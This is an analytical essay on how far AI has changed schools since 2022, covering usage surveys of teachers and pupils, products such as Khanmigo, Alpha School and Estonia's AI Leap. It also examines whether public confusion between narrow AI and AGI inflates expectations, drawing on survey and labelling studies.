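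This might not last, because teacher use has levelled off before. After use stayed flat in 2024, the maths educator Dan Meyer wrote in *Education Week: Teacher AI Use Hasn't Budged in a Year* that AI enthusiasts had blamed low use on weak models and a lack of training, but that much better models had since come out and made no difference. Use then nearly doubled within a year. Experts who spoke to Langreo credited training and the AI that companies such as Google and Microsoft had built into software teachers already used. The share of teachers who had had at least one training session on AI rose from 29% to 50%. In the 2025 survey, 21% of teachers had never used AI and did not plan to, so use could grow by at most about 18 more points before it reached people who had decided against it.

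Pupils' use of AI was still rising quickly in 2025. RAND found that the share using it for homework rose between May and December from 30% to 46% in middle schools and from 49% to 63% in high schools, according to K-12 Dive. RAND's figure of 54% for both groups together was for use "for school", which could include work in class. It must measure something different from the May homework figures, because their average would lie between 30% and 49%. In spring 2026, 70% of American teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). The sample was 1,017 people aged 13 to 17, according to Education Week, so it excluded the youngest middle school pupils, who use AI less.

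England has followed a similar path. Teacher Tapp, an app that puts three questions a day to more than 10,000 teachers, asked about AI in November and December 2025. Wespieser reports in *From novelty to normal* that most teachers were using it for schoolwork every week and only 12% had never done so. Of these non-users, 56% were worried about its reliability, while only 19% lacked confidence in learning to use it. Evidence that the tools are accurate may therefore do more than training to persuade these teachers to use them.

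### What teachers do with it

Teachers mostly use AI before and after lessons. Of the English teachers who had used it, 54% had planned lessons with it, 50% had made quizzes and 41% had written letters to parents. Only 11% had used it to deliver a lesson.

Teacher Tapp also asked whether teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, which is a much better measure of how far their work has changed. Only 14% had, and just 1% had used it for the whole plan, although nearly half of all English teachers say they plan lessons with AI (54% of the 88% who have used it).

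A teacher can benefit a lot from AI without using it for every lesson, for example by having it simplify a text for pupils who are new to English. Wespieser describes teachers adapting materials to different reading ages and drafting plans for pupils with special needs. These uses might matter more to those pupils than one would expect from the averages.

The best-known estimate of the time AI saves teachers is Gallup's. American teachers who used AI at least weekly thought it saved them 5.9 hours a week, or about 220 hours (six working weeks) over a school year. Only 32% of teachers used it that often, so their savings average 1.9 hours a week across all teachers, not counting any time saved by less frequent users.

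The 5.9 hours is also imprecise, because Gallup added up teachers' estimates of the time they saved on each task, to the nearest half-hour. A teacher who saved 20 minutes on each of six tasks would round each to half an hour and report three hours instead of two. Teachers who save the most time also have the most reason to use AI every week, so persuading other teachers to do the same would probably save them less.

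Barnard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which teachers with ChatGPT spent less time preparing lessons, and outside reviewers rated their materials about as good as those of teachers without it. However, students in another trial found AI-assisted classes less interesting and felt less motivated, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*.

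### Homework and assessment

Pupils have changed how they work more than teachers have, largely without asking. Nearly two-thirds of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, or about 45% of all teenagers, use it in ways that Common Sense Media classes as handing off critical thinking. The researchers chose which uses to count, and reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere. Most students told RAND that using AI to brainstorm or look up facts is not cheating, but they did not say the same about using it to get answers directly.

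Schools have been slow to set rules. Only about one in three middle and high school students told RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule on AI and homework. Only 7% of high school students said their school permitted using AI for homework, although 63% did so. Those who used it without permission were not necessarily breaking a rule, since many schools had none. Ash and Senseman found in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that in early 2026, 18% of teachers had formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI, 48% had only informal guidance and 34% had none. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*, reports that half of American schools have no policy at all. The 6% figure suggests that even written policies may not help much.

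Researchers have measured pupils' use of AI for homework much more often than teachers' response to it. Little is known about how many teachers have moved essays into the classroom or stopped giving marks for homework. The gap is serious because such changes would be the clearest sign that AI had altered teaching even where teachers avoid using it themselves.

Some examining bodies have changed their rules explicitly because of AI. In early 2023 the International Baccalaureate, whose diploma is taught in schools around the world, said that students could quote ChatGPT in their essays if they credited it. In December 2025 the accountancy body ACCA announced that it would stop most candidates from sitting exams remotely, because cheating technology was outpacing its safeguards. ACCA's decision is a real change in how people earn a qualification, but it returns candidates to the older arrangement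 of sitting exams in exam centres.

### Products that schools buy

Most of this use involves general-purpose chatbots. Wespieser finds that even frequent users among English teachers rely mainly on ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, which are easy to access and often come with software the school already has. Products made for education have many registered users, but most do not use them often.

*How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* examines the most active 5% of educators on MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers. This group of about 87,000 people includes anyone who visited on at least 52 days between May 2023 and November 2025, an average of less than two days a month. The other 95% visited on fewer days, although many of them must have joined partway through.

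Khanmigo shows how much the choice of measure matters for pupils:

- **Access.** Khan Academy's *Imagine a world where every learner thrives* counts 2.0 million Khanmigo "users" in 2024–25, and defines a user as anyone who had access at any point in the year.
- **Any engagement.** Only around 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*.
- **Volume.** The same post gives an average of 269,000 interactions each weekday. Set against 2.0 million people with access, that is about one interaction per person every seven or eight school days. (This is rough, because the two figures come from different school years.)
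- **Use during lessons.** In the Tennessee trial, where pupils had set times for practice, nearly all of them tried Khanmigo, but Oreopoulos and Low found that the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised.

A district that paid for Khanmigo could truthfully say that all its pupils have it, that most have tried it, or that few use it. Putting it into the timetable gets pupils to try it but does much less to make them rely on it for help.

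In Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Sal Khan calls Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, "a non-event" for a lot of students. He compares it to a tutor who sits at the back of the class and waits for pupils to come over. Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, says students aren't good at asking questions. A geometry teacher at an Indiana high school that adopted Khanmigo early told Chalkbeat that her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. She has stopped using it, though her superintendent still considers it helpful.

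Khan does not accept that AI tutoring has failed. He writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that Khanmigo worked as intended for students who engaged, and that it had to become a more central part of their practice. The new version offers help at the moment a pupil needs it. According to *Built in the Open*, Khan Academy launched the original in March 2023, decided in January 2025 to rebuild it and planned to give the new version to all its districts in summer 2026. Even with early access to GPT-4 and millions of pupils, Khan Academy took more than three years to get from its first version to its second. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly a capable model becomes a usable product.

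Use of the AI reading tutor was low in the trials by Robinson and colleagues, and Chalkbeat reports that the children who did log on were more likely to be doing well already. If that is typical, a product that schools buy to help struggling pupils may mostly reach pupils who are not struggling.

### Staff, curricula and qualifications

Schools have started to teach about AI. In a survey of 499 American educators in December 2025 and January 2026, nearly 8 in 10 said that high school students in their district had lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly, and 73% said the same of grades 6 to 8, according to Education Week. *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026) reports that most teacher training programmes also offer at least some instruction on AI. AI clearly caused these changes in what schools teach, but they are small, because a district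 can add a few lessons about chatbots without anyone's permission and without changing the maths syllabus.

Evidence of an effect on staffing is much harder to find. Teacher numbers and class sizes depend mainly on birth rates and budgets. If an American district employed fewer teachers in 2026 than in 2022, falling enrolment or the end of federal pandemic funding would usually be a better explanation than AI. Attributing the fall to AI would require evidence that districts that adopted it cut more posts than similar districts that didn't, or at least a statement from a district that software had taken over the work. In England, the government elected in 2024 had promised to recruit 6,500 more teachers, so it was not planning for AI to replace them.

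AI could also change how schools organise teaching, for example by drawing up timetables around small groups or deciding which pupils get a tutor. Barnard and colleagues say researchers have done little to evaluate such uses. Some schools may therefore be changing in ways that nobody has measured.

### Estonia and Alpha School

In February 2025 Estonia's government announced AI Leap, a partnership with private companies to give about 20,000 upper secondary pupils access to AI tools and train about 3,000 teachers, starting that September. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s.

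Estonia's AI Leap shows that a small, well-connected country can go from announcement to launch in about seven months. That is far quicker than England's curriculum reform, but Estonia had an easier task, because buying licences and training teachers does not require agreement on a new syllabus. The plan kept teachers in charge of lessons and was meant to change how they and their pupils work. It could still lead to structural change if teachers who have used AI for several years press for different exams.

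Researchers will find it difficult to establish whether AI Leap improves learning. Offering it to whole year groups avoids comparing keen volunteers with everyone else, but leaves few similar pupils without the programme. Researchers could compare participants with earlier year groups, although many of those pupils already had chatbots on their phones. A staggered start, with a lottery deciding which schools began a year later, would have made the programme's effect clearer.

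Alpha School, a group of private schools that began in Texas, has gone much further in changing who teaches. Pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from software and the rest on workshops and projects. Adults called guides motivate and supervise them but do not teach the academic subjects in the usual way. This is a structural change, and it is close to what Seldon predicted in 2017. Much of the software is adaptive practice of a kind that predates ChatGPT, so Alpha is better evidence about narrow AI than about general AI.

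Alpha advertises that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others and score near the top of the country on standardised tests. These results could reflect which children attend the school rather than how it teaches them. Fees at its best-known campuses are $40,000 a year or more, and parents have to be rich and unusually interested in education to choose such a school. Alpha measures progress as well as final scores, which accounts for the fact that its pupils may start ahead, but not for the possibility that the same children, with the same parents, would have progressed quickly anywhere.

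Tuition-free schools on the same model would allow a fairer test. If more children applied than there were places, and the school chose by lottery, researchers could compare the children who got places with those who didn't, whose parents had been just as keen. People connected with Alpha have applied to run publicly funded online schools. Arizona approved one in December 2024, but Pennsylvania rejected another the following month and called the model untested. Regulators there wanted evidence before they would let the school open, but the best evidence would come from running it. One option would be to approve a small school that admits children by lottery.

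### What this means for the argument for slow change

The pattern since 2022 is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The use of AI in schools spread within about three years, but work changed mainly where one person could change it alone. Anything that needed a committee's agreement has hardly changed. Their claim that deployment is not the same as diffusion describes Khanmigo very well.

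The same pattern would also appear if schools were waiting for better technology, in which case change could come much faster later. Until recently, no AI system could plausibly have taken over a class, so the fact that none has is weak evidence of how schools would respond to one that could. The strongest current models have been available for about one school term.

A few years without structural change in schools are only weak evidence that change will be slow. Suppose someone thinks structural change is equally likely to take decades or to come by 2032. If it will take decades, the probability of seeing little structural change by the end of 2026 is very high, say 98%. If it will come by 2032, that probability is still perhaps 80%, because most of the change would come after 2026. Having seen little change, the person should now give the slow forecast a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80),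 or about 55%, up from 50%. If schools still look the same in 2031, that will be much stronger evidence for slow change.

Usage surveys also can't show whether AI is good for pupils. A school's usage figures could double while its pupils learned less, because the surveys count a pupil who has a chatbot write an essay as a user, just like one who asks it for a test on photosynthesis.

School leaders expect more change than has happened so far. Kaufman and colleagues note that in a large survey in 2023–24, at least 90% of American superintendents agreed that AI "will transform the way we educate students within five years", though only a little over a third had plans to train or support teachers in using it. Gaines (2026) reports in *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* that most teachers now think AI will affect education more than computers or the internet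 did. The superintendents' five years end in 2028–29. By then, nearly every pupil may be using AI in a school with the same teachers, timetable and exams, so whether the superintendents were right will depend on what "transform" means.

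## What the public understands by AI, and whether confusion distorts expectations

Perhaps so many superintendents expected AI to transform schools within five years because they misunderstood it. According to a common argument, people hear about a single thing called "AI", assume today's tools have general intelligence or even a mind, and so expect or fear too much from them in schools.

Many people misunderstand AI, but the argument also requires their misunderstanding to raise expectations, and some common mistakes should lower them. For example, a teacher who thinks ChatGPT looks up answers in a database has little reason to expect it to write an original essay about a story the class made up that morning.

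### Confusion in material written for educators

Some material meant to explain AI to teachers adds to the confusion. A brief for teachers in Alberta, from about 2019, divides AI into narrow and general. It describes AGI as able to think, learn and solve problems on the scale of a human being, then equates it with "human-level consciousness or sentience", as in science fiction films. This treats competence and consciousness as the same thing, though Searle's Chinese room was designed to separate them. A teacher who took the brief literally might ignore a machine because it wasn't conscious, even if it could do every pupil's homework.

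In *AGI*, a position paper on AGI in education, Latif, Mai and colleagues (2023) encouraged readers to expect too much. They define AGI as able to do any intellectual work that a person can, and call it a future technology. Later they refer to ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "AGI tools", although elsewhere they say only that ChatGPT is "gradually moving towards AGI". They also write that AGI can understand emotions and adapt its teaching to each student, and that it is "the clear winner" over narrow AI in education. A headteacher could easily take these claims as a description of ChatGPT, but in the Turkish trial the GPT-4 of 2023 got only about half the practice problems right.

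Quesen (2025), an assessment specialist at the American research organisation WestEd, risks the opposite mistake. She classes Khanmigo, Duolingo and Grammarly as narrow AI, and says AGI would be a generalist that could evaluate any student work, from poetry to maths proofs, as an experienced teacher can. "Narrow" describes Khanmigo's purpose but not the language model inside it, which can attempt to mark a poem or a proof. Teachers who learn that every tool in their school is narrow may conclude that they have years to decide what to do about homework, as readers of Ou's report could have in 2020. Quesen does not conclude this herself, and advises schools to start auditing their tools now and to have students compare their own work with what AI produces.

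The mistakes in these documents point in different directions, so a reader who believed everything in them would not necessarily expect too much of AI. The documents also show only what people wrote for teachers, who may have believed something else or never read them.

### What people think AI is

*From tools to thieves* (2025) sorts the metaphors that Americans use for AI into 20 main groups. The most common were a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain capable of reasoning (10%) and a powerful search engine (9%). Another 8% described something like a robot that tries to think, and 1% an all-knowing god. About a fifth of the answers suggested a mind, while about a quarter compared AI to a tool, a search engine or data-processing software. A metaphor is a loose guide to belief, because someone who calls AI a brain may only mean that it is good at logic.

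*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which the median member of the American public gave a 5% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024, and the median AI researcher gave 1%. For 2034, the medians were 30% and 25%. At least half of the public therefore thought it very unlikely that the AI of 2024 had experiences, and the typical answer was not far from the researchers'.

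People who know less about AI seem to describe it more flatteringly. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), younger Americans and those with low AI literacy favoured words like "smart" and "intelligent" in their definitions. Older people and those with high literacy preferred "artificial" and "fast", and people with extensive preparation, such as more than five years of work experience, used terms like "training" and "model". But many of the fears in the study did not depend on overestimating AI. Misinformation was one of the main themes, and most people who raised it mentioned deepfakes, which existing software can make.

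Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center described a similar mixture to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Pew finds that Americans are willing to use AI for daily chores but increasingly worried about its effect on society, and one of their main fears is that it will erode human abilities. A parent can fear this without believing in AGI, and the fear has some support from the trials in which students copied answers from a chatbot and then did worse without it.

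Teachers' understanding matters more directly to schools. For *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026) asked 132 teachers open questions between September and November 2025, as the government was introducing AI and coding into the curriculum. They discarded two sets of answers that appeared to be AI-generated. Of the remaining 130 teachers, 55.4% defined AI as technology that mimics people, 40% defined it by its practical uses and 4.6% focused on risks or limits.

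Aji and colleagues also asked what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer:

| Type of answer | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| A vague account of input and output, often restating the question | 69.2% |
| It searches the internet or a database | 21.5% |
| Technical terms, such as "tokenization" | 4.6% |
| It adapts to the user's habits | 4.6% |

These results are not as bad as they look. "Technology that mimics people" is close to many textbook definitions. Language models don't write by searching the internet, but ChatGPT can also search the web, so a teacher who said it does might have been describing something she had seen. Aji and colleagues recruited teachers through professional contacts, and 61% came from West Java, so the percentages may not apply to the whole country. The general picture is still believable, especially as the ministry had reported training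 only about 63,000 of Indonesia's 3.9 million teachers.

Aji and colleagues found that these teachers largely accepted AI in education but understood it poorly. That doesn't show that poor understanding made them accept it. If 80% of a group of teachers accept AI and 70% cannot explain how it works, at least 50% must fall into both groups, even if understanding has no effect on acceptance. The Indonesian teachers were also well aware that AI could make learning shallower and encourage dishonesty, risks that teachers can recognise without knowing how a chatbot works.

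Children may be easier to mislead. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 7- to 9-year-olds tended to repeat the wrong answers that a group of robots had all given on a simple visual task. It also cites research in which smart voice assistants led children to overestimate the devices' intelligence and defer to them. In both cases the children were responding to machines that spoke to them, so teaching them the phrase "narrow AI" would probably have made little difference. Letting them see the machine make an obvious mistake might work better.

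### Whether the label changes what people expect

Labels could matter more to adults, who often read about a product before they use it. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, on software that makes decisions about people. The researchers called the software by different terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program". The term affected how complex participants thought the software was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

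This is the best evidence that a label can change opinions by itself. However, the experiments were about decision-making software, and teachers might react differently to a tutor they could try themselves. A change in trust is also not necessarily a mistake. To show that the word "AI" makes people trust a system *too much*, researchers would have to compare people's trust with how well the system works.

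Inie and colleagues tested human-like language instead, and found no overall effect on trust. They invented eight pairs of products and wrote two short pitches for each product, one using human-like terms, such as saying that the system "knows" or "decides" something, and one describing it plainly. In each pair, participants saw one product with a human-like pitch and the other with a plain one, assigned at random. They then chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give better output. If human-like language increased trust, they should have chosen the product with the human-like pitch more than half the time, but overall the 954 participants, most of them from South Africa and the UK, did not. The wording seemed to matter for some products and some kinds of human-like language, but in no consistent direction.

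The result challenges critics who treat the effect as established. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* asserts that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) argues that metaphors such as "learning" and "deciding" greatly distort debates about AI, and worries that officials who take them literally will let AI judge court cases. Rehak makes a conceptual argument and does not measure the distortion. Rehak could still be right about officials who hear such words for years, since Inie and colleagues tested only single pitches of under 80 words.

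People may also fear AI because they picture the wrong kind. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), based on a two-wave survey, found that people became less accepting of AI after the boom. It suggests that respondents who worry about AI making decisions may be imagining an autonomous general intelligence instead of the statistical models that organisations mostly use. The survey did not test this explanation. Some respondents may instead have used a chatbot, noticed it inventing a fact and decided they didn't want similar software judging their loan applications.

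None of these studies compared the labels "narrow AI" and "AGI". Whether that particular distinction affects what teachers or parents expect remains unknown.

### The gap between the public and Anthropic's staff

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, expected more of AI than American adults did. This suggests that confusion is not the main reason for high expectations, because if it were, people who know AI well should expect less than the public does.

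*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says that in August 2026, 10,980 adults answered through an opt-in online panel and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Respondents saw a list of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and estimated when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert, whether or not companies would use it. They did not need to know what AGI means to answer.

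| Question | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (people with jobs) | More than half |
| AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less | 26% (people who use AI at work) | 59% |

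The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. This is evidence against the idea that the public thinks today's tools have general intelligence, because people who thought so should have rated the tools more highly than the staff did. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. Employees who have seen it cut a day's work to two hours may find it easier to imagine it doing most of their job.

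Knowing about AI did not remove people's fears about jobs either. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

The comparison has weaknesses. If some adults greatly overrate current tools and others underrate them, their mistakes could cancel out in the averages. The public could also answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did, depending on the question. Confused people may have been especially likely to give that answer. But even if 21% had said "don't know" to the Nobel question and all of them really expected such a discovery, the public's figure would rise only to about 52%.

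Anthropic's staff are not a neutral standard, because they benefit if their employer succeeds and people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work there. Both they and the American public could also be expecting too much. When Sacher and colleagues entered the answers into an economic model, the median American's implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Even 5.4% is about twice the usual American rate, and Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably consider both figures far too high.

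The staff's answers about what AI will be able to do, though, have held up well so far. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, which is a Nobel-level discovery even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The public may have started to revise its view. The pollsters repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, soon after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The survey can't show whether the announcement caused the rise.

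Misunderstanding might help explain why the public expects less. A search engine finds what somebody has already written, so a person who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine has no reason to expect discoveries from it. This is speculation, but it fits the evidence at least as well as the idea that confusion inflates expectations.

### Who benefits from loose terms

Companies that sell software to schools have an obvious reason to use "AI" loosely. *Time for a Pause* (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, 2024), a brief from the National Education Policy Center, calls it a "slippery term" that marketers can apply to almost any digital product. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (Gillani, Eynon and colleagues, 2023) adds that companies and researchers often don't explain which methods they mean. A company can use "AI tutor" for software that models what each student knows or for software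 that moves a student on after three correct answers in a row. A headteacher who has read that AI tutors raise test scores might then buy one that has little in common with those in the trials.

AI laboratories may benefit from vagueness about AGI. Melanie Mitchell says in Tech & Learning's *AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)* that the definition is "meant to be fluid" so that companies can claim to have achieved AGI as needed. The claims in September that AGI had arrived fit her description because they came without a definition or a test. But she is inferring the companies' motive, and researchers with no commercial interest in AGI also disagree about the definition.

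Journalists also benefit from loose terms, because a headline about "AI" is shorter and more exciting than one about adaptive software for teaching fractions. Williamson and colleagues blame marketing and uncritical reporting for drawing attention away from more immediate dangers in schools, such as surveillance and the loss of pupils' privacy.

Critics of AI often object to the term itself. Bender (2026), a linguist who also worked on the experiment with human-like pitches, points out that the term covers protein prediction, chess programs, translation, face matching and chatbots. In Tech Policy Press' *Artifice and Intelligence*, the privacy advocate Emily Tucker blames the term's spread largely on technology companies' marketing and market power. But a broad term can also help critics, because they can use one system's failure as evidence against all the others. Williamson and colleagues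 cite a study in which six teams of data scientists failed to predict children's life outcomes accurately, and say it casts serious doubt on using AI in areas like education. The study is a good reason to distrust software that predicts which pupils will drop out, but the pause they recommend would also cover chatbots, and the study is hardly evidence about whether a chatbot can explain fractions.

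Williamson and colleagues also argue that promotional language puts schools under "tremendous pressure" to accept AI as inevitable. Such language could well influence purchasing, since officials don't want to seem behind the times, but Williamson and colleagues do not measure how many purchases it causes. Teachers do not simply follow the advertising. Their use of AI was flat in 2024, when promotion was intense, and levelled off again in 2026. Pupils needed little persuading to use ChatGPT, because it would do their homework. Promotional language is therefore more likely to affect what districts buy than what people in schools use.

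### When neither label fits

It may be unfair to blame the public for confusing narrow and general AI, because the two-way division is itself out of date. A teacher who hesitated to call the ChatGPT of 2023 either one was right, since it was broad but unreliable. Some of the mistakes in the material for educators may be excusable for the same reason. Latif and colleagues were not alone in connecting language models with AGI, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI. Their more serious mistake was to treat AGI sometimes as a future system that could do anything and sometimes as a product that schools already had.

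Teaching everyone the correct definitions would therefore not help schools much. Someone who knows them could still not know whether a chatbot can pass the Year 9 history assignment. A head can find out in an afternoon by giving the chatbot the assignment and asking a colleague to mark the result alongside some pupils' essays, without telling her which is which.

Researchers could test the claim about confusion just as directly. They could show parents and teachers the same recording of a maths tutor at work, choosing at random whether to call it "maths software", "narrow AI", "AI" or "AGI". Participants would predict how many pupils in a class would pass a test after a month with the tutor, and the researchers would compare these predictions with the results of a real trial. If people who saw the label "AGI" made higher and less accurate predictions than those who saw "maths software", the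 label would be distorting their expectations. Giving half the participants a short explanation of how the tutor works would show whether better understanding corrects the error.

Finding enough people for such an experiment would not be difficult. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI in late 2025, including people who don't use it, and plans to repeat the survey regularly. But until someone runs the experiment, the claim that confusion makes people expect too much of AI in schools will remain untested.
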